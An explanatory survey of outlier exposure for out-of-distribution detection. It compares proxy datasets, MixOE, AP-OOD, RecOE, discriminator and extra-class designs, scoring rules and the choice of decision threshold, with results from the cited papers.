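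The researchers trained language models to predict a uniform distribution over their vocabulary when given Wikipedia text. This lowered FPR90 from 48.5% to 0.98% for a word-level model, but only from 99.0% to 89.4% for a character-level model.

### What makes a good auxiliary set

Hendrycks and colleagues found that variety among the proxies mattered a lot. They exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes and measured the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR). Their test mixture had one outlier for every five ID images, so chance AUPR would be about 17%. Ten outlier classes gave 78.5%, thirty gave 85.1% and fifty gave 85.3%, and further classes barely helped. Each CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images, so adding classes may also have added images.

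Other results separate the effect of variety from that of size more clearly. Using only 50,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images as outliers hardly reduced detection performance. The CIFAR-10 training set also has 50,000 images, but in only ten classes, and using it as the outlier set for a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly improved detection over using no outliers.

Proxies also had to be realistic. When the researchers used ID photographs with added noise as proxies, the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new outliers no better than before. Uniform noise fails as a proxy for much the same reason. Images from a generative model also worked less well than real ones.

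Even real data can contain such shortcuts. If only the proxies had capital letters, a network could lower its loss using capitals alone. For the character model, the researchers therefore converted the Wikipedia text to lower case and deleted characters that never occurred in the ID text. They report that making the proxies more like the ID data significantly improved detection in their text experiments.

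The exact source mattered less. Replacing Wikipedia with books from Project Gutenberg changed the average AUROC on SST from 89.3% to 90.1%.

### Choosing and mixing proxies

Since close proxies are useful, a natural next step is to give more weight to the ones the network handles worst. Hendrycks and colleagues found that this improved detection of the hardest outliers but made noise and similar inputs slightly harder to detect. A detector trained mostly on difficult photographs apparently learns too little about easy cases.

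POEM (2022) selects proxies more systematically. It keeps a probability distribution over possible boundaries between ID data and outliers, repeatedly samples a boundary from it, and trains on the proxies close to that boundary. Random sampling lets the method explore regions where the boundary is still uncertain.

Recent comparisons show little benefit from selecting outliers. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) lists results for several methods that do this. It treats ID as the positive class, so FPR95 is the share of outliers missed. On CIFAR-10, POEM has an FPR95 of 17.81%, against 13.76% for plain OE. POEM uses an energy-based loss, so a fairer comparison is with a version of OE that has an energy loss but no selection. That version reaches 18.15% on CIFAR-10, slightly worse than POEM, and 66.94% on ImageNet-1K,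 slightly better than POEM's 67.81%.

Mixture Outlier Exposure (MixOE), from 2023, fills the gap between ID images and proxies by blending them. As Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa (2025), in *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection*, set it out, the method draws a random share $m$ between 0 and 1 and mixes both the pixels and the target probabilities:

$$\tilde{x} = m\,x_{\text{in}} + (1-m)\,x_{\text{out}}, \qquad \tilde{y} = m\,y_{\text{in}} + (1-m)\,u$$

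Here $y_{\text{in}}$ puts all the probability on the correct class, and $u$ is the uniform distribution. With ten classes, an even blend of a dog image and a chair image gets a target of 55% for dog and 5% for each of the other classes. This trains the classifier to become gradually less confident as an image moves away from the ID data.

Shinohara and colleagues moved the blending from the pixels to the logits. They also added a consistency penalty, which is the distance between the blended logits of two images and the logits of the blended image. Their ID data were species of bird, types of aircraft and species of butterfly, with some classes held out to serve as outliers and filtered web images as proxies. With $m$ drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the results were:

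| Method | FPR95, birds | FPR95, aircraft | FPR95, butterflies | Accuracy, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixOE | 3.50% | 1.22% | 1.43% | 84.88% |
| Logit blending | 12.75% | 5.90% | 3.52% | 82.75% |
| MixOE with consistency penalty | 0.37% | 0.52% | 1.56% | 79.63% |
| Logit blending with consistency penalty | 0.83% | 0.00% | 1.04% | 81.50% |

Blending logits alone made detection worse on all three datasets. The improvement came from the consistency penalty, which helped ordinary MixOE almost as much but lowered both methods' accuracy on birds. The paper reports one figure per setting, with no measure of spread, so differences of a fraction of a point may be due to chance.

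The effect of blending also seems to depend on the dataset. In the comparison by Shen and colleagues, MixOE's FPR95 on CIFAR-10 is 13.57%, about the same as plain OE's, but on ImageNet-1K it is worse, at 70.12% against 61.94% for plain OE.

### How few outliers are enough

In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) studied how many proxies a detector needs when the ID data have no class labels. In their main test, one class, such as dragonflies, counts as normal and all the other classes in the dataset count as outliers. One of their detectors is the ordinary binary discriminator from the previous section, trained on the normal class and random photographs.

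On a set of 30 ImageNet classes, this discriminator needed only about 256 random proxies to beat the best earlier method, which used no proxies and had an average AUROC of 91.6%. With the full auxiliary set, the discriminator reached 97.7%. It is surprising that about 256 proxies were enough, because so few images can cover hardly any of the ways an image might differ from the 30 classes.

The second detector changes only the last step of the network. An ordinary discriminator draws a flat boundary through its feature space, so that everything on one side is normal, however far away it lies. The alternative maps each image to a feature vector $\phi(x)$ and outputs

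$$D(x) = e^{-\|\phi(x)\|^2}$$

With this change, the classifier labels an image normal only if its features lie near the origin. This guards against the failure in the one-dimensional example, where the discriminator labeled an outlier at −4 normal.

The closed region helped when there were very few proxies. The ordinary discriminator overtook it at about 8 random proxies on CIFAR-10, and at about 32 on ImageNet and on a dataset of bird species. Above those numbers, the choice of detector made little difference.

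Liznerski and colleagues then reduced the auxiliary set to one image. For each of ten ImageNet classes, they searched for the single proxy image that gave the best result on the test data. The detector with the closed region reached an average AUROC of 79.3% with its best single proxies, about the same as with 32 random ones. The ordinary discriminator reached 75.5% with its best proxies and fell to 26.3%, far below chance, with its worst. This search isn't possible in practice because it uses the test outliers. The worst proxies were often similar in colour to the normal images, which suggests that close proxies may be less useful when there are only a few of them.

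These small numbers depend on the normal data being uniform. When the researchers reversed the test, treating all classes but one as normal, both detectors needed more proxies. A classifier with many classes is closer to this second case, so 256 photographs would probably be too few.

Random photographs also do little to help detect subtle defects. On MVTec-AD, a dataset of manufactured objects such as screws with and without damage, the two detectors scored about 66% and 70% with the full auxiliary set, while the best specialised method scored about 99%. Adding more photographs hardly changed the two detectors' scores. A damaged screw looks almost the same as an intact one, and a classifier can separate intact screws from cats and trucks without detecting damage.

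Large pretrained models can further reduce the need for proxies. Liznerski and colleagues used CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, to compare each image with the phrases "a photo of a" followed by the normal class, and "a photo of something". On the 30 ImageNet classes, this reached 99.88% without further training, and fine-tuning with proxies raised it only to 99.90%. For handwritten digits, which CLIP recognises poorly, fine-tuning with handwritten letters as proxies raised the average from 59.0% to 96.0%.

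### Small auxiliary sets for text

Large and varied auxiliary sets are not always available. For example, a translation model for a less widely spoken language may have little other text to use as outliers. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) designed a detector for language models that can work without auxiliary outliers and improves as more become available.

A language model represents a text as a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word). Earlier detectors averaged these vectors, which can hide what makes a text unusual. Suppose every ID text has one token at (1, 1) and another at (−1, −1), while every OOD text has tokens at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to (0, 0), so a detector that uses only the average can't tell them apart.

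AP-OOD replaces the average with several learned weighted averages. Each one has a vector $w_j$ that determines, through a softmax, how much weight each token receives. The detector measures the result along $w_j$, subtracts the same measurement for the ID training texts taken together, and squares the difference. Adding up these squares gives a distance $d^2(x)$ that should be small for ID texts. With $N$ ID texts and $N'$ proxies, the loss is

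$$L = \frac{1}{N+N'}\Big[\sum_{\text{ID}} d^2(x) - \lambda \sum_{\text{proxies}} \log\big(1 - e^{-d^2(x)}\big)\Big]$$

This treats $e^{-d^2}$ as the probability of being ID, as the detector with a closed region does. The first sum pulls ID texts inwards and the second pushes proxies away. Without proxies, the second sum drops out and another term stops the vectors $w_j$ from shrinking to zero. The language model remains unchanged.

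Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on a model that summarises BBC news articles, using web text as proxies. Without training on proxies, the detector had an average FPR95 (with ID as positive) of 4.67% over four outlier sets, against 27.84% for the best earlier method. The researchers still used some web text to choose the settings. Training on 10,000 proxies lowered the figure to 0.11%. An older method trained on the same proxies reached 0.67%, so the new averaging mattered much less once proxies were available.

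Proxies were less dependable for English-to-French translation. Training on 100,000 proxies lowered the average FPR95 from 75.25% to 49.40%. The rate fell from 91.07% to 11.63% on religious text, but rose from 89.19% to 95.91% on legal text and from 61.55% to 79.79% on medical text. Hofmann and colleagues warn that the auxiliary set determines the shape of the boundary, which may not suit the outliers that appear in use.

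### Separating features instead of probabilities

Shen and colleagues propose RecOE, which acts on the feature vector just before the classifier's last layer, whereas plain OE acts on the output probabilities. They assume that the features of ID images vary mainly along a limited number of directions, and that those of the proxies vary mainly along others.

The method learns one set of directions for each group. It scales a feature vector to length one, subtracts the average for a group to get $z$, and then measures how much of $z$ that group's directions fail to capture:

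$$E = \|z - UU^{\top}z\|^2$$

The columns of $U$ are the learned directions, 64 for CIFAR-10 and 512 for ImageNet-1K. An ID image should have a small error $E_{\text{in}}$ with the ID directions and a large error $E_{\text{aux}}$ with the proxy directions, so the score is $E_{\text{aux}} - E_{\text{in}}$. Training adjusts the network and both sets of directions together, lowering each group's error with its own directions and raising its error with the other group's, up to a margin. Another term discourages overlap between the two sets.

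The results, again with ID as positive, are much better than those of plain OE:

| ID dataset | FPR95, OE | FPR95, RecOE | AUROC, OE | AUROC, RecOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13.76% | 4.36% | 97.53% | 98.68% |
| ImageNet-1K | 61.94% | 36.32% | 81.58% | 91.06% |

On CIFAR-10, most of this gain depended on the loss term that pushes each group away from the other's directions. Removing it raised FPR95 from 4.36% to 29.19%. The stated margin for ImageNet-1K is 5, but the squared error cannot exceed 4 because the scaled features and their average have length at most one. The margin therefore has no effect, and training keeps pushing for larger errors.

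Using proxies does not guarantee a better detector. In the same comparison, Mahalanobis++, which measures distances between features and uses no proxies, reaches an FPR95 of 49.54% on ImageNet-1K, better than plain OE. However, its network has lower classification accuracy, 68.72% against 75.90%.

How much the proxies help depends on the outlier set. RecOE misses 7.85% of iNaturalist's photographs of plants and animals, while Mahalanobis++ misses 50.15%. On textures the order reverses, with RecOE missing 55.08% and Mahalanobis++ 5.71%. The proxies come from ImageNet-21K, which has many classes of living things, so iNaturalist may be closer to what RecOE trained on. The poor result on textures is consistent with Liznerski and colleagues' finding that random photographs help little there.

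Shen and colleagues ran a harder test in which both groups came from ImageNet-1K, with 100 classes as ID data and 800 others as proxies. RecOE did better than OE at the single threshold used for FPR95 (63.57% against 69.17%) but worse overall, with an AUROC of 80.78% against 85.78%. They take the lower FPR95 as a sign that RecOE does not depend solely on a diverse auxiliary set. That is hard to conclude from this test, since 800 classes are already very diverse and OE ranked the images better with the same proxies.

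## Ways to build the detector into a classifier

Outlier Exposure keeps the outputs of an ordinary classifier and changes only its loss. A developer with the same in-distribution images and stand-in outliers could instead train a separate discriminator or add an outlier output to the classifier. Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what each option estimates when training succeeds perfectly, then compared them experimentally.

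### Five designs

The simplest design is a separate discriminator. An ordinary classifier with $K$ outputs learns from the ID images alone. A second network learns from both the ID images and the proxies, and its single output, $D(x)$, estimates $p(\text{in} \mid x)$, the probability that an input is ID. Neither network affects the other, so a developer can add the discriminator to a classifier already in use.

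A shared discriminator does both jobs with one network, which has $K+1$ outputs. A softmax over the first $K$ gives the class probabilities, and the last output gives the logit of $D(x)$. The loss has three terms:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log p(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log D(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{proxies}}\big[-\log(1 - D(x'))\big]$$

The classification term uses only the first $K$ outputs and the other two terms use only the last, so the tasks affect each other only through the layers below. The discriminator terms need no class labels, so unlabelled ID images can help too. Hendrycks and colleagues tried something similar with a "confidence branch", an added output that estimates how confident the network should be. Fine-tuning this branch on proxies lowered its FPR95 on CIFAR-10, with OOD as the positive class, from 38.7% to 20.8%.

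A $K$-class classifier can detect outliers through an extra class, which gives it $K+1$ outputs under a single softmax. The developer labels every stand-in outlier $K+1$ and trains with ordinary cross-entropy. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues, 2021) recommends this design for its simplicity. Its detector flags an input when the probability of the extra class reaches a threshold.

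The OE loss uses only the classifier's usual $K$ outputs and trains it to give all classes equal probability on the proxies. The loss comes from *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017), which says proxies should be close to the ID data and generates them with a network.

The energy loss of Liu and colleagues also keeps the usual outputs. It adds to the classification loss a penalty on energies that fall on the wrong side of two margins:

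$$\lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\max(0,\,E(x) - m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{proxies}}\big[\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}} - E(x'))^2\big]\Big)$$

Suppose $m_{\text{in}} = -23$ and $m_{\text{out}} = -5$. An ID image with an energy of −15 incurs a penalty of $8^2 = 64$, which pushes its energy down, and a proxy with the same energy incurs a penalty of $10^2 = 100$, which pushes its energy up. (The paper appears to swap the candidate values for the two margins, since the loss works as described only if $m_{\text{in}}$ is the lower one.)

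This penalty need not interfere with classification, because the energy can shift without changing the class probabilities. Treating ID inputs as the positive class, Liu and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 3.32% on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning with this loss, compared with 8.53% for their run of OE.

### Three scores

With unlimited data, a classifier with an extra class gives each known class $k$ the probability $p(\text{in} \mid x)\,p(k \mid x, \text{in})$. The second factor is the probability of the class if the input is ID. The extra class receives the rest, $1 - p(\text{in} \mid x)$. A developer can therefore score an input by one minus the probability of the extra class, or by the largest probability among the known classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues call these scores $s_1$ and $s_2$, and they derive a third, $s_3$, for the maximum softmax probability of a classifier trained with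 the OE loss:

$$s_1(x) = p(\text{in} \mid x)$$

$$s_2(x) = p(\text{in} \mid x)\,\max_y p(y \mid x, \text{in})$$

$$s_3(x) = p(\text{in} \mid x)\Big[\max_y p(y \mid x, \text{in}) - \frac{1}{K}\Big] + \frac{1}{K}$$

Both kinds of discriminator estimate $s_1$ directly, and the energy loss leads to the same ranking. For a single input with $p = p(\text{in} \mid x)$, when the energy $E$ lies between the margins, the expected penalty is proportional to $p\,(E - m_{\text{in}})^2 + (1-p)(m_{\text{out}} - E)^2$. This is smallest at $E = p\,m_{\text{in}} + (1-p)\,m_{\text{out}}$, so the best energy falls steadily as $p$ rises.

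The scores can differ in which of two inputs they rank as more familiar. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier, with $K = 10$, receives a photograph of an apple and one of a dog. The apple photograph resembles the ID images in style but fits none of the classes well. The dog photograph is unusual, but the animal is clearly recognisable.

| Input | $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ | Largest class probability | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ |
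|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Dog | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

The apple looks more familiar than the dog under $s_1$. The other two scores reverse the order because they include a class term as a factor, and this term is low when no known class is clearly more likely than the others. An input scores well on them only if it resembles the ID data more than it resembles the proxies and fits a known class.

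The class term protects against poor proxies. If real outliers followed the same distribution as the proxies, $s_1$ would already give the best possible ranking, and adding the class term could make it worse, since the first row of the table might equally describe a blurred ID photograph that shows either a cat or a dog.

Although $s_2$ and $s_3$ usually give similar rankings, Bitterwolf and colleagues construct a case in which only $s_3$ fails. A classifier must identify the country that issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin has a national design, and the other is the same in every country. Half the training photographs show the common side, for which the best prediction is a probability of $1/K$ for each of the $K$ countries. The proxies are photographs of poker chips, and the OE loss trains the classifier to predict the same probabilities for them.

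With ten countries, $s_3$ is therefore 0.1 for both the common side of a coin and a chip, although the two are easy to tell apart. The score $s_2$ is 0.1 for the coin but zero for the chip. Choosing another score would not help an OE classifier distinguish them, because its ten outputs are identical for both objects.

### The same training for every design

Bitterwolf and colleagues trained 40-layer Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained each network for 100 passes through the ID data, using two proxies for every ID image and weighting the two groups equally. The proxies were about nine million photographs from OpenImages, shrunk to CIFAR size. They chose OpenImages because 80 Million Tiny Images had been withdrawn over offensive content.

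Unlike the other models, the energy model started from the plain classifier and was fine-tuned for only ten passes, so its results are less comparable. In the table, FPR95 treats ID inputs as positive, so it is the percentage of outliers missed. The averages cover seven outlier sets for CIFAR-10 and six for CIFAR-100.

| Design and score | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-10, house numbers | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 images | CIFAR-100, average |
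|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier, softmax | 53.0 | 47.9 | 60.4 | 67.6 |
| Separate discriminator, $s_1$ | 23.5 | 6.2 | 83.8 | 32.5 |
| Separate discriminator and plain classifier, $s_3$ | 21.4 | 13.2 | 60.0 | 41.9 |
| Shared discriminator, $s_1$ | 19.6 | 4.7 | 77.5 | 31.9 |
| Shared discriminator, $s_2$ | 16.0 | 8.6 | 58.8 | 33.0 |
| Extra class, $s_1$ | 18.8 | 2.4 | 72.0 | 31.1 |
| Extra class, $s_2$ | 16.5 | 7.5 | 55.2 | 33.3 |
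| OE loss, $s_3$ | 15.2 | 9.6 | 54.1 | 35.0 |
| Energy loss, $s_1$ | 18.6 | 10.4 | 65.6 | 35.9 |

Every design trained on proxies beat the plain classifier by a wide margin on average. But the averages overstate how well these designs work, because they missed almost no outliers in three of the seven test sets used with CIFAR-10 (classrooms and two kinds of noise). Most of the remaining misses were in CIFAR-100 and 80 Million Tiny Images.

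On CIFAR-10, the score mattered more than the design. Averaged over five runs, OE missed 15.5% of outliers, the extra class with $s_2$ 16.0%, and the shared discriminator with $s_2$ 16.3%. The standard deviations were between 0.3 and 0.6 points, so these three are hard to tell apart. With $s_1$, the extra class missed 19.2% and the shared discriminator 20.5%.

The order changed on CIFAR-100, where the extra class did best with $s_1$. It missed 31.1% of outliers over five runs, compared with 35.5% with $s_2$ and 35.2% for OE. With a hundred classes, the classifier is right only about 77% of the time, so it is unsure about many ID images, and a class term lowers their scores. The threshold must then be lower to accept 95% of ID images, which lets more outliers through. When the outliers were house numbers, the extra class missed 11.6% of them with $s_1$ and 37.1% with $s_2$.

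Sharing a network with the classifier improved the discriminator. On CIFAR-10, its average miss rate fell from 23.5% to 19.6%, and its miss rate on photographs of celebrities' faces fell from 8.7% to 0.9%. Learning to tell cats from dogs probably gives the network features that also help it recognise things that are neither. Classification accuracy barely changed, going from 95.16% to 95.28%.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the discriminator. When Bitterwolf and colleagues combined a shared discriminator with the class probabilities of the separately trained plain classifier, the average was 15.96%, about the same as when both parts came from one network. A developer who doesn't want to replace a working classifier could therefore train a second network on both tasks and use only its discriminator output.

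The shared design has a larger advantage when labels are scarce. When only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images had class labels, its discriminator could still learn from all the images and missed 28.4% of outliers. OE used only the labelled images and missed 86.4%. OE's classification accuracy was also lower, at 72.5% against 86.7% for the shared design.

### Why near outliers reversed the order

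The separate discriminator missed 83.8% of CIFAR-100 images, although it missed none of the held-out OpenImages photographs. The plain classifier, which had never seen a proxy, missed 60.4% of the CIFAR-100 images. The gap in AUROC on CIFAR-100 was larger, with 58.6% for the discriminator and 89.6% for the plain classifier. Because of this gap, the discriminator had a lower AUROC averaged over all seven sets (89.0% against 91.9%), despite its much better average FPR95.

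The density ratio may explain this. A CIFAR-100 photograph is rare among both the CIFAR-10 images and the proxies, so $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ depends on which of the two sets it is rarer in. Both CIFAR datasets are subsets of 80 Million Tiny Images, while the OpenImages photographs come from a different source and had to be shrunk. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that even a different resizing method can give a discriminator an easy cue that is useless on other outliers. If the discriminator relies partly on such cues, it will rate CIFAR-100 images as almost certainly ID.

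When $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ is close to 1, both $s_2$ and $s_3$ reduce to the largest class probability, which is the plain softmax score. Consistent with this, combining the separate discriminator with the plain classifier through $s_3$ lowered misses on near outliers from the discriminator's 83.8% to 60.0%, almost the same as the plain classifier's 60.4%. The proxies therefore gave the combined score almost no advantage over the plain classifier. OE did somewhat better, at 54.1%.

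With the datasets swapped, so that CIFAR-100 was the ID data and CIFAR-10 images were the outliers, training on nine million proxies made detection slightly worse, even with the class term. The plain classifier missed 80.6% of the outliers, OE missed 84.6% and the extra class with $s_2$ missed 84.5%.

Proxies from 80 Million Tiny Images removed the reversal on CIFAR-10. The shared discriminator then missed 24.7% of CIFAR-100 images, while the plain classifier missed 62.9%. These proxies came from the same collection as the outliers, so the discriminator could not use an image's source as a shortcut. They also probably showed many of the same subjects as the outliers.

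The choice of proxies mattered more than the choice of design. With Tiny Images as proxies for CIFAR-10, the shared discriminator, extra class, OE and energy models all missed between 7.4% and 9.0% of outliers on average. The OE and energy models came from earlier work. With house numbers as proxies, OE, the extra class and the shared discriminator missed between 46.3% and 73.0% on average. In that case, the class term raised the shared discriminator's average AUROC from 58.5% to 90.2%. A discriminator trained against uniform noise had an average AUROC of 45.9%, which is worse than chance.

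When the situation is unknown, Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend $s_2$ with either an extra class or a shared discriminator. The CIFAR-100 results show that this cautious choice performs worse than $s_1$ when the proxies are good enough for $s_1$ to work.

### The dispute over the extra class

Early work favoured the OE loss over an extra class. *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues, 2019) reports that an extra class did worse in the 2017 paper that introduced the loss, and that the experiments of Hendrycks and colleagues also supported the loss. A plausible reason is that an extra class requires proxies as different as chairs and fish to raise the same logit, which is a single linear function of the network's features, while the OE loss requires only that no known class stand out.

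Thulasidasan and colleagues acknowledge this objection but report much better results for the extra class. They used 100,000 Tiny Images as stand-in outliers and treated OOD inputs as the positive class when measuring FPR95. Against photographs of scenes, the extra class had an FPR95 of 0.22% on CIFAR-10, compared with 17.3% for OE, and 23.4% on CIFAR-100, compared with 49.8% for OE. Against house numbers, its advantage on CIFAR-100 was small (40.5% compared with 42.9%), and its result varied by about 12 points between runs.

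These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the design, because Thulasidasan and colleagues took the OE figures from the original paper instead of retraining OE alongside their own model. The experiments of Bitterwolf and colleagues are better suited to comparing the designs. Averaged over five pairings of ID data and proxies, the extra class with $s_2$ missed 19.6% of outliers and OE missed 19.5%. On one pairing, which used larger ImageNet photographs of animals with other ImageNet classes as proxies, the extra class missed 4.8% and OE missed 4.3%. An extra class evidently performs about as well as OE, without the large advantage that Thulasidasan and colleagues found.

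They also count the lack of a weight $\lambda$ to tune as an advantage of the extra class, but its loss in effect fixes $\lambda$ at 1. When Bitterwolf and colleagues lowered $\lambda$ to 0.1 for an extra class on CIFAR-100, the average share of outliers missed using the score $s_3$ rose from 33.4% to 41.2%.

### Far from all the training data

Vernekar and colleagues describe a case where the extra class should do better. The 2017 paper recommended proxies close to the ID data, in the hope that confidence would also be low on everything farther out, but Vernekar and colleagues argue that it usually won't be. The proof by Hein and colleagues implies that a ReLU network will nearly always be confident in some class far from the data. With only $K$ outputs, that has to be a known class, but adding an extra class lets the network be confident in that one instead.

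They tested this on two-dimensional data, with two ID classes drawn from normal distributions centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0). The proxy outliers lay in a thin region around each class, and the test outliers were spread over a square 100 units wide. The classifier trained with the OE loss assigned many distant outliers to an ID class with high confidence. The classifier with an extra class assigned the distant outliers to that class.

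When the proxies covered the whole square, both methods worked and neither was clearly better. This is consistent with the formulas of Bitterwolf and colleagues, which describe the best output where training data exist but do not determine how a network extrapolates beyond them. Vernekar and colleagues admit they cannot guarantee that the extra class will score highest in every distant region. They think the problem can arise with images too, despite the limited range of pixel values.

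### A test on apple leaves

Few comparisons of these designs use anything but standard benchmarks. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, used 15,675 photographs of apple leaves taken in the field, divided into four diseases and a healthy class, and trained classifiers on 8,527 of them. The proxies were 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, a set of pictures that classifiers trained on ImageNet tend to misclassify with high confidence. The outliers were cars, textures and flowers:

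| Method | AUROC, cars | AUROC, textures | AUROC, flowers | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier, softmax | 48.2% | 77.5% | 41.5% | 93.4% |
| Separate yes-or-no output for each class, no proxies | 75.1% | 84.4% | 79.4% | 94.2% |
| Extra class | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 94.4% |
| OE loss | 87.3% | 93.3% | 82.6% | 93.6% |
| Energy loss | 93.8% | 94.2% | 95.2% | 92.3% |

The extra class did best by far, but Shah leaves it out of the ranking and treats it as an approximate upper bound because it requires labelled outliers from the start. This is a weak reason, since OE and the energy loss also had to know which images were proxies. All three methods used the same 1,600 proxies, none of which came from the test sets.

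It is still hard to tell how much of the advantage comes from the extra class. Shah trained that model from general ImageNet weights, with a separate yes-or-no output for each class. The OE and energy models started from the finished leaf classifier and used a lower learning rate. The separate outputs alone, without any proxies, raised the AUROC on flowers from 41.5% to 79.4%. OE might also have gained from a fresh start, but Shah found training with it from scratch unstable on a dataset of this size.

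The paper reports no repeated runs, and its text gives the plain classifier's AUROC on flowers as 58%, while its results table gives 41.5%. The outliers were also easy for a person to reject. A grower's photographs are more likely to include leaves from other crops, or apple leaves with a disease missing from the training data, but Shah didn't test either kind.

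## Whether a trained discriminator removes the need for a threshold

Each of these detectors outputs a number, and the system needs a rule for turning that number into a decision. Because a discriminator outputs a probability, the system could flag an input whenever OOD is more likely than ID, which sets the threshold at 0.5. If that rule were sound, developers would not have to pick a threshold the way they do for softmax and energy scores.

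### The case for a trained score

Softmax and energy scores come from classifiers trained for a different task, telling the known classes apart. Suppose all ten CIFAR-10 classes share some feature, such as a single object filling most of the frame. That feature may be very useful for rejecting photographs of rooms or crowds, but ordinary classifier training doesn't reward learning it because it doesn't help tell the classes apart. A discriminator's loss rises with every stand-in outlier it accepts, so its training favours whatever features separate the stand-ins from in-distribution images.

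Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee*, compared two detectors built on the same small convolutional network. Handwritten 4s were the ID data and 9s were the outliers. Both detectors had to keep false alarms to an average of at most 10% of all alarms. A detector trained on 4s alone found 3% of the 9s, while a classifier trained to separate known 4s from an unlabelled mixture of 4s and 9s found 93%. The 9s in the mixture were the same images the classifier then had to find, so this test is close to the best case for a trained score.

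The advantage is less certain when the training outliers are few or unsuitable. In *Integrative conformal p-values for powerful out-of-distribution testing with labeled outliers*, Liang, Sesia and Sun (2022) point out that a model trained only on ID data can detect many more outliers than a binary classifier, especially when the data have many dimensions and the classes differ greatly in size. Poor proxies can have the same effect. For example, Bitterwolf and colleagues' separate discriminator did worse than plain softmax on near outliers.

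*Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar reversal with a separate detector attached to a scene classifier. On images of house numbers, the detector's AUROC was 99.8%, compared with 94.8% for softmax. On harder test sets, for which people had judged whether each image class fitted a known scene, scores computed from the logits generally did better than the detector. But the detector was a one-class support vector machine, so the result is only indirect evidence about discriminators trained on outliers.

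### Why 0.5 is still a threshold

A developer who flags inputs scoring below 0.5 still sets a threshold on the density ratio by choosing how many proxies to train on. The optimal discriminator outputs $D^*(x) = r(x)/(r(x)+c)$, where $r$ is the ratio of ID density to proxy density and $c$ is the number of proxies per ID sample in training. This output is below 0.5 when $r(x) < c$. The rule therefore flags inputs with a density ratio below 1 if training uses equal numbers of each, and below 1/4 if it uses four ID samples for every proxy.

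Marandon and colleagues derive the same dependence for their classifier, whose best output varies with the sizes of the two training sets and the weight on each kind of error. They also show that if the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, replaces cross-entropy, the best output is only a yes or a no. The training set sizes and error weights then fix the threshold, so it can't be adjusted after training.

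Those sizes rarely match the proportions in deployment. Suppose a developer trains a discriminator on equal numbers of ID samples and proxies, but only 1% of the inputs in deployment are OOD, and these outliers follow the same distribution as the proxies. An input for which the discriminator outputs 0.1 looks 90% likely to be OOD, since inputs like it are nine times as common among the proxies as among the ID samples. But ID inputs outnumber outliers by 99 to 1 in deployment, so the odds that the input is ID are 99 to 9, or 11 to 1, and the probability that it is OOD is about 8%.

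In general, if $\pi$ is the share of OOD inputs in use, then

$$P(\text{OOD} \mid x) = \frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)\,r(x)}$$

The system makes the fewest errors if it flags an input when this probability exceeds one half. When $\pi$ is 1%, the density ratio must be below 1/99 for this to happen, so the cut-off on the discriminator's output falls from 0.5 to 0.01.

The one-dimensional example from earlier shows the size of the effect. There the ID inputs had mean 0, the proxies had mean 4, and the 0.5 cut-off lay at $x = 2$. For 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are outliers distributed like the proxies, the expected errors are:

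| Cut-off on $D$ | Inputs flagged | False alarms | Missed outliers | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $x$ above 2 | 225 | 2 | 227 |
| 0.01 | $x$ above 3.15 | 8 | 20 | 28 |

Both rows use the same discriminator, which is the best possible for these data. Moving the cut-off removes about seven eighths of the errors.

Fewest errors is the right aim only if both kinds of error cost the same. Let a false alarm cost $a$ and a missed outlier cost $b$. Flagging an input is worthwhile when $b\,P(\text{OOD} \mid x)$ exceeds $a\,P(\text{ID} \mid x)$, which for a discriminator trained on equal numbers means

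$$D(x) < \frac{\pi b}{\pi b + (1-\pi)\,a}$$

If 1% of inputs are OOD and missing an outlier is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is about 0.17. The default of 0.5 is correct only if missing an outlier is 99 times as bad, because that exactly offsets the rarity of outliers.

A developer who knew $\pi$ and both costs could compute the cut-off from this formula, but the share of outliers is usually unknown and may change from week to week. The formula also assumes that the discriminator's probabilities are accurate and that the real outliers resemble the proxies. Accuracy matters most near the cut-off, and a network trained on finite data may not reliably distinguish a probability of 0.01 from one of 0.001. Developers can instead set the cut-off on held-out ID data, as they would for a confidence score. For example, VOS trains a discriminator on virtual outliers sampled in feature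 space and sets its cut-off so that 95% of ID inputs pass.

### A comparison on out-of-scope queries

Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) compared a threshold, an extra class and a separate binary classifier on the same data in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*. Their dataset, now known as CLINC150, contains short requests to a digital assistant. There are 22,500 queries covering 150 intents, such as transferring money or asking for a joke, and 1,200 out-of-scope queries that match none of them, such as "how are my sports teams doing".

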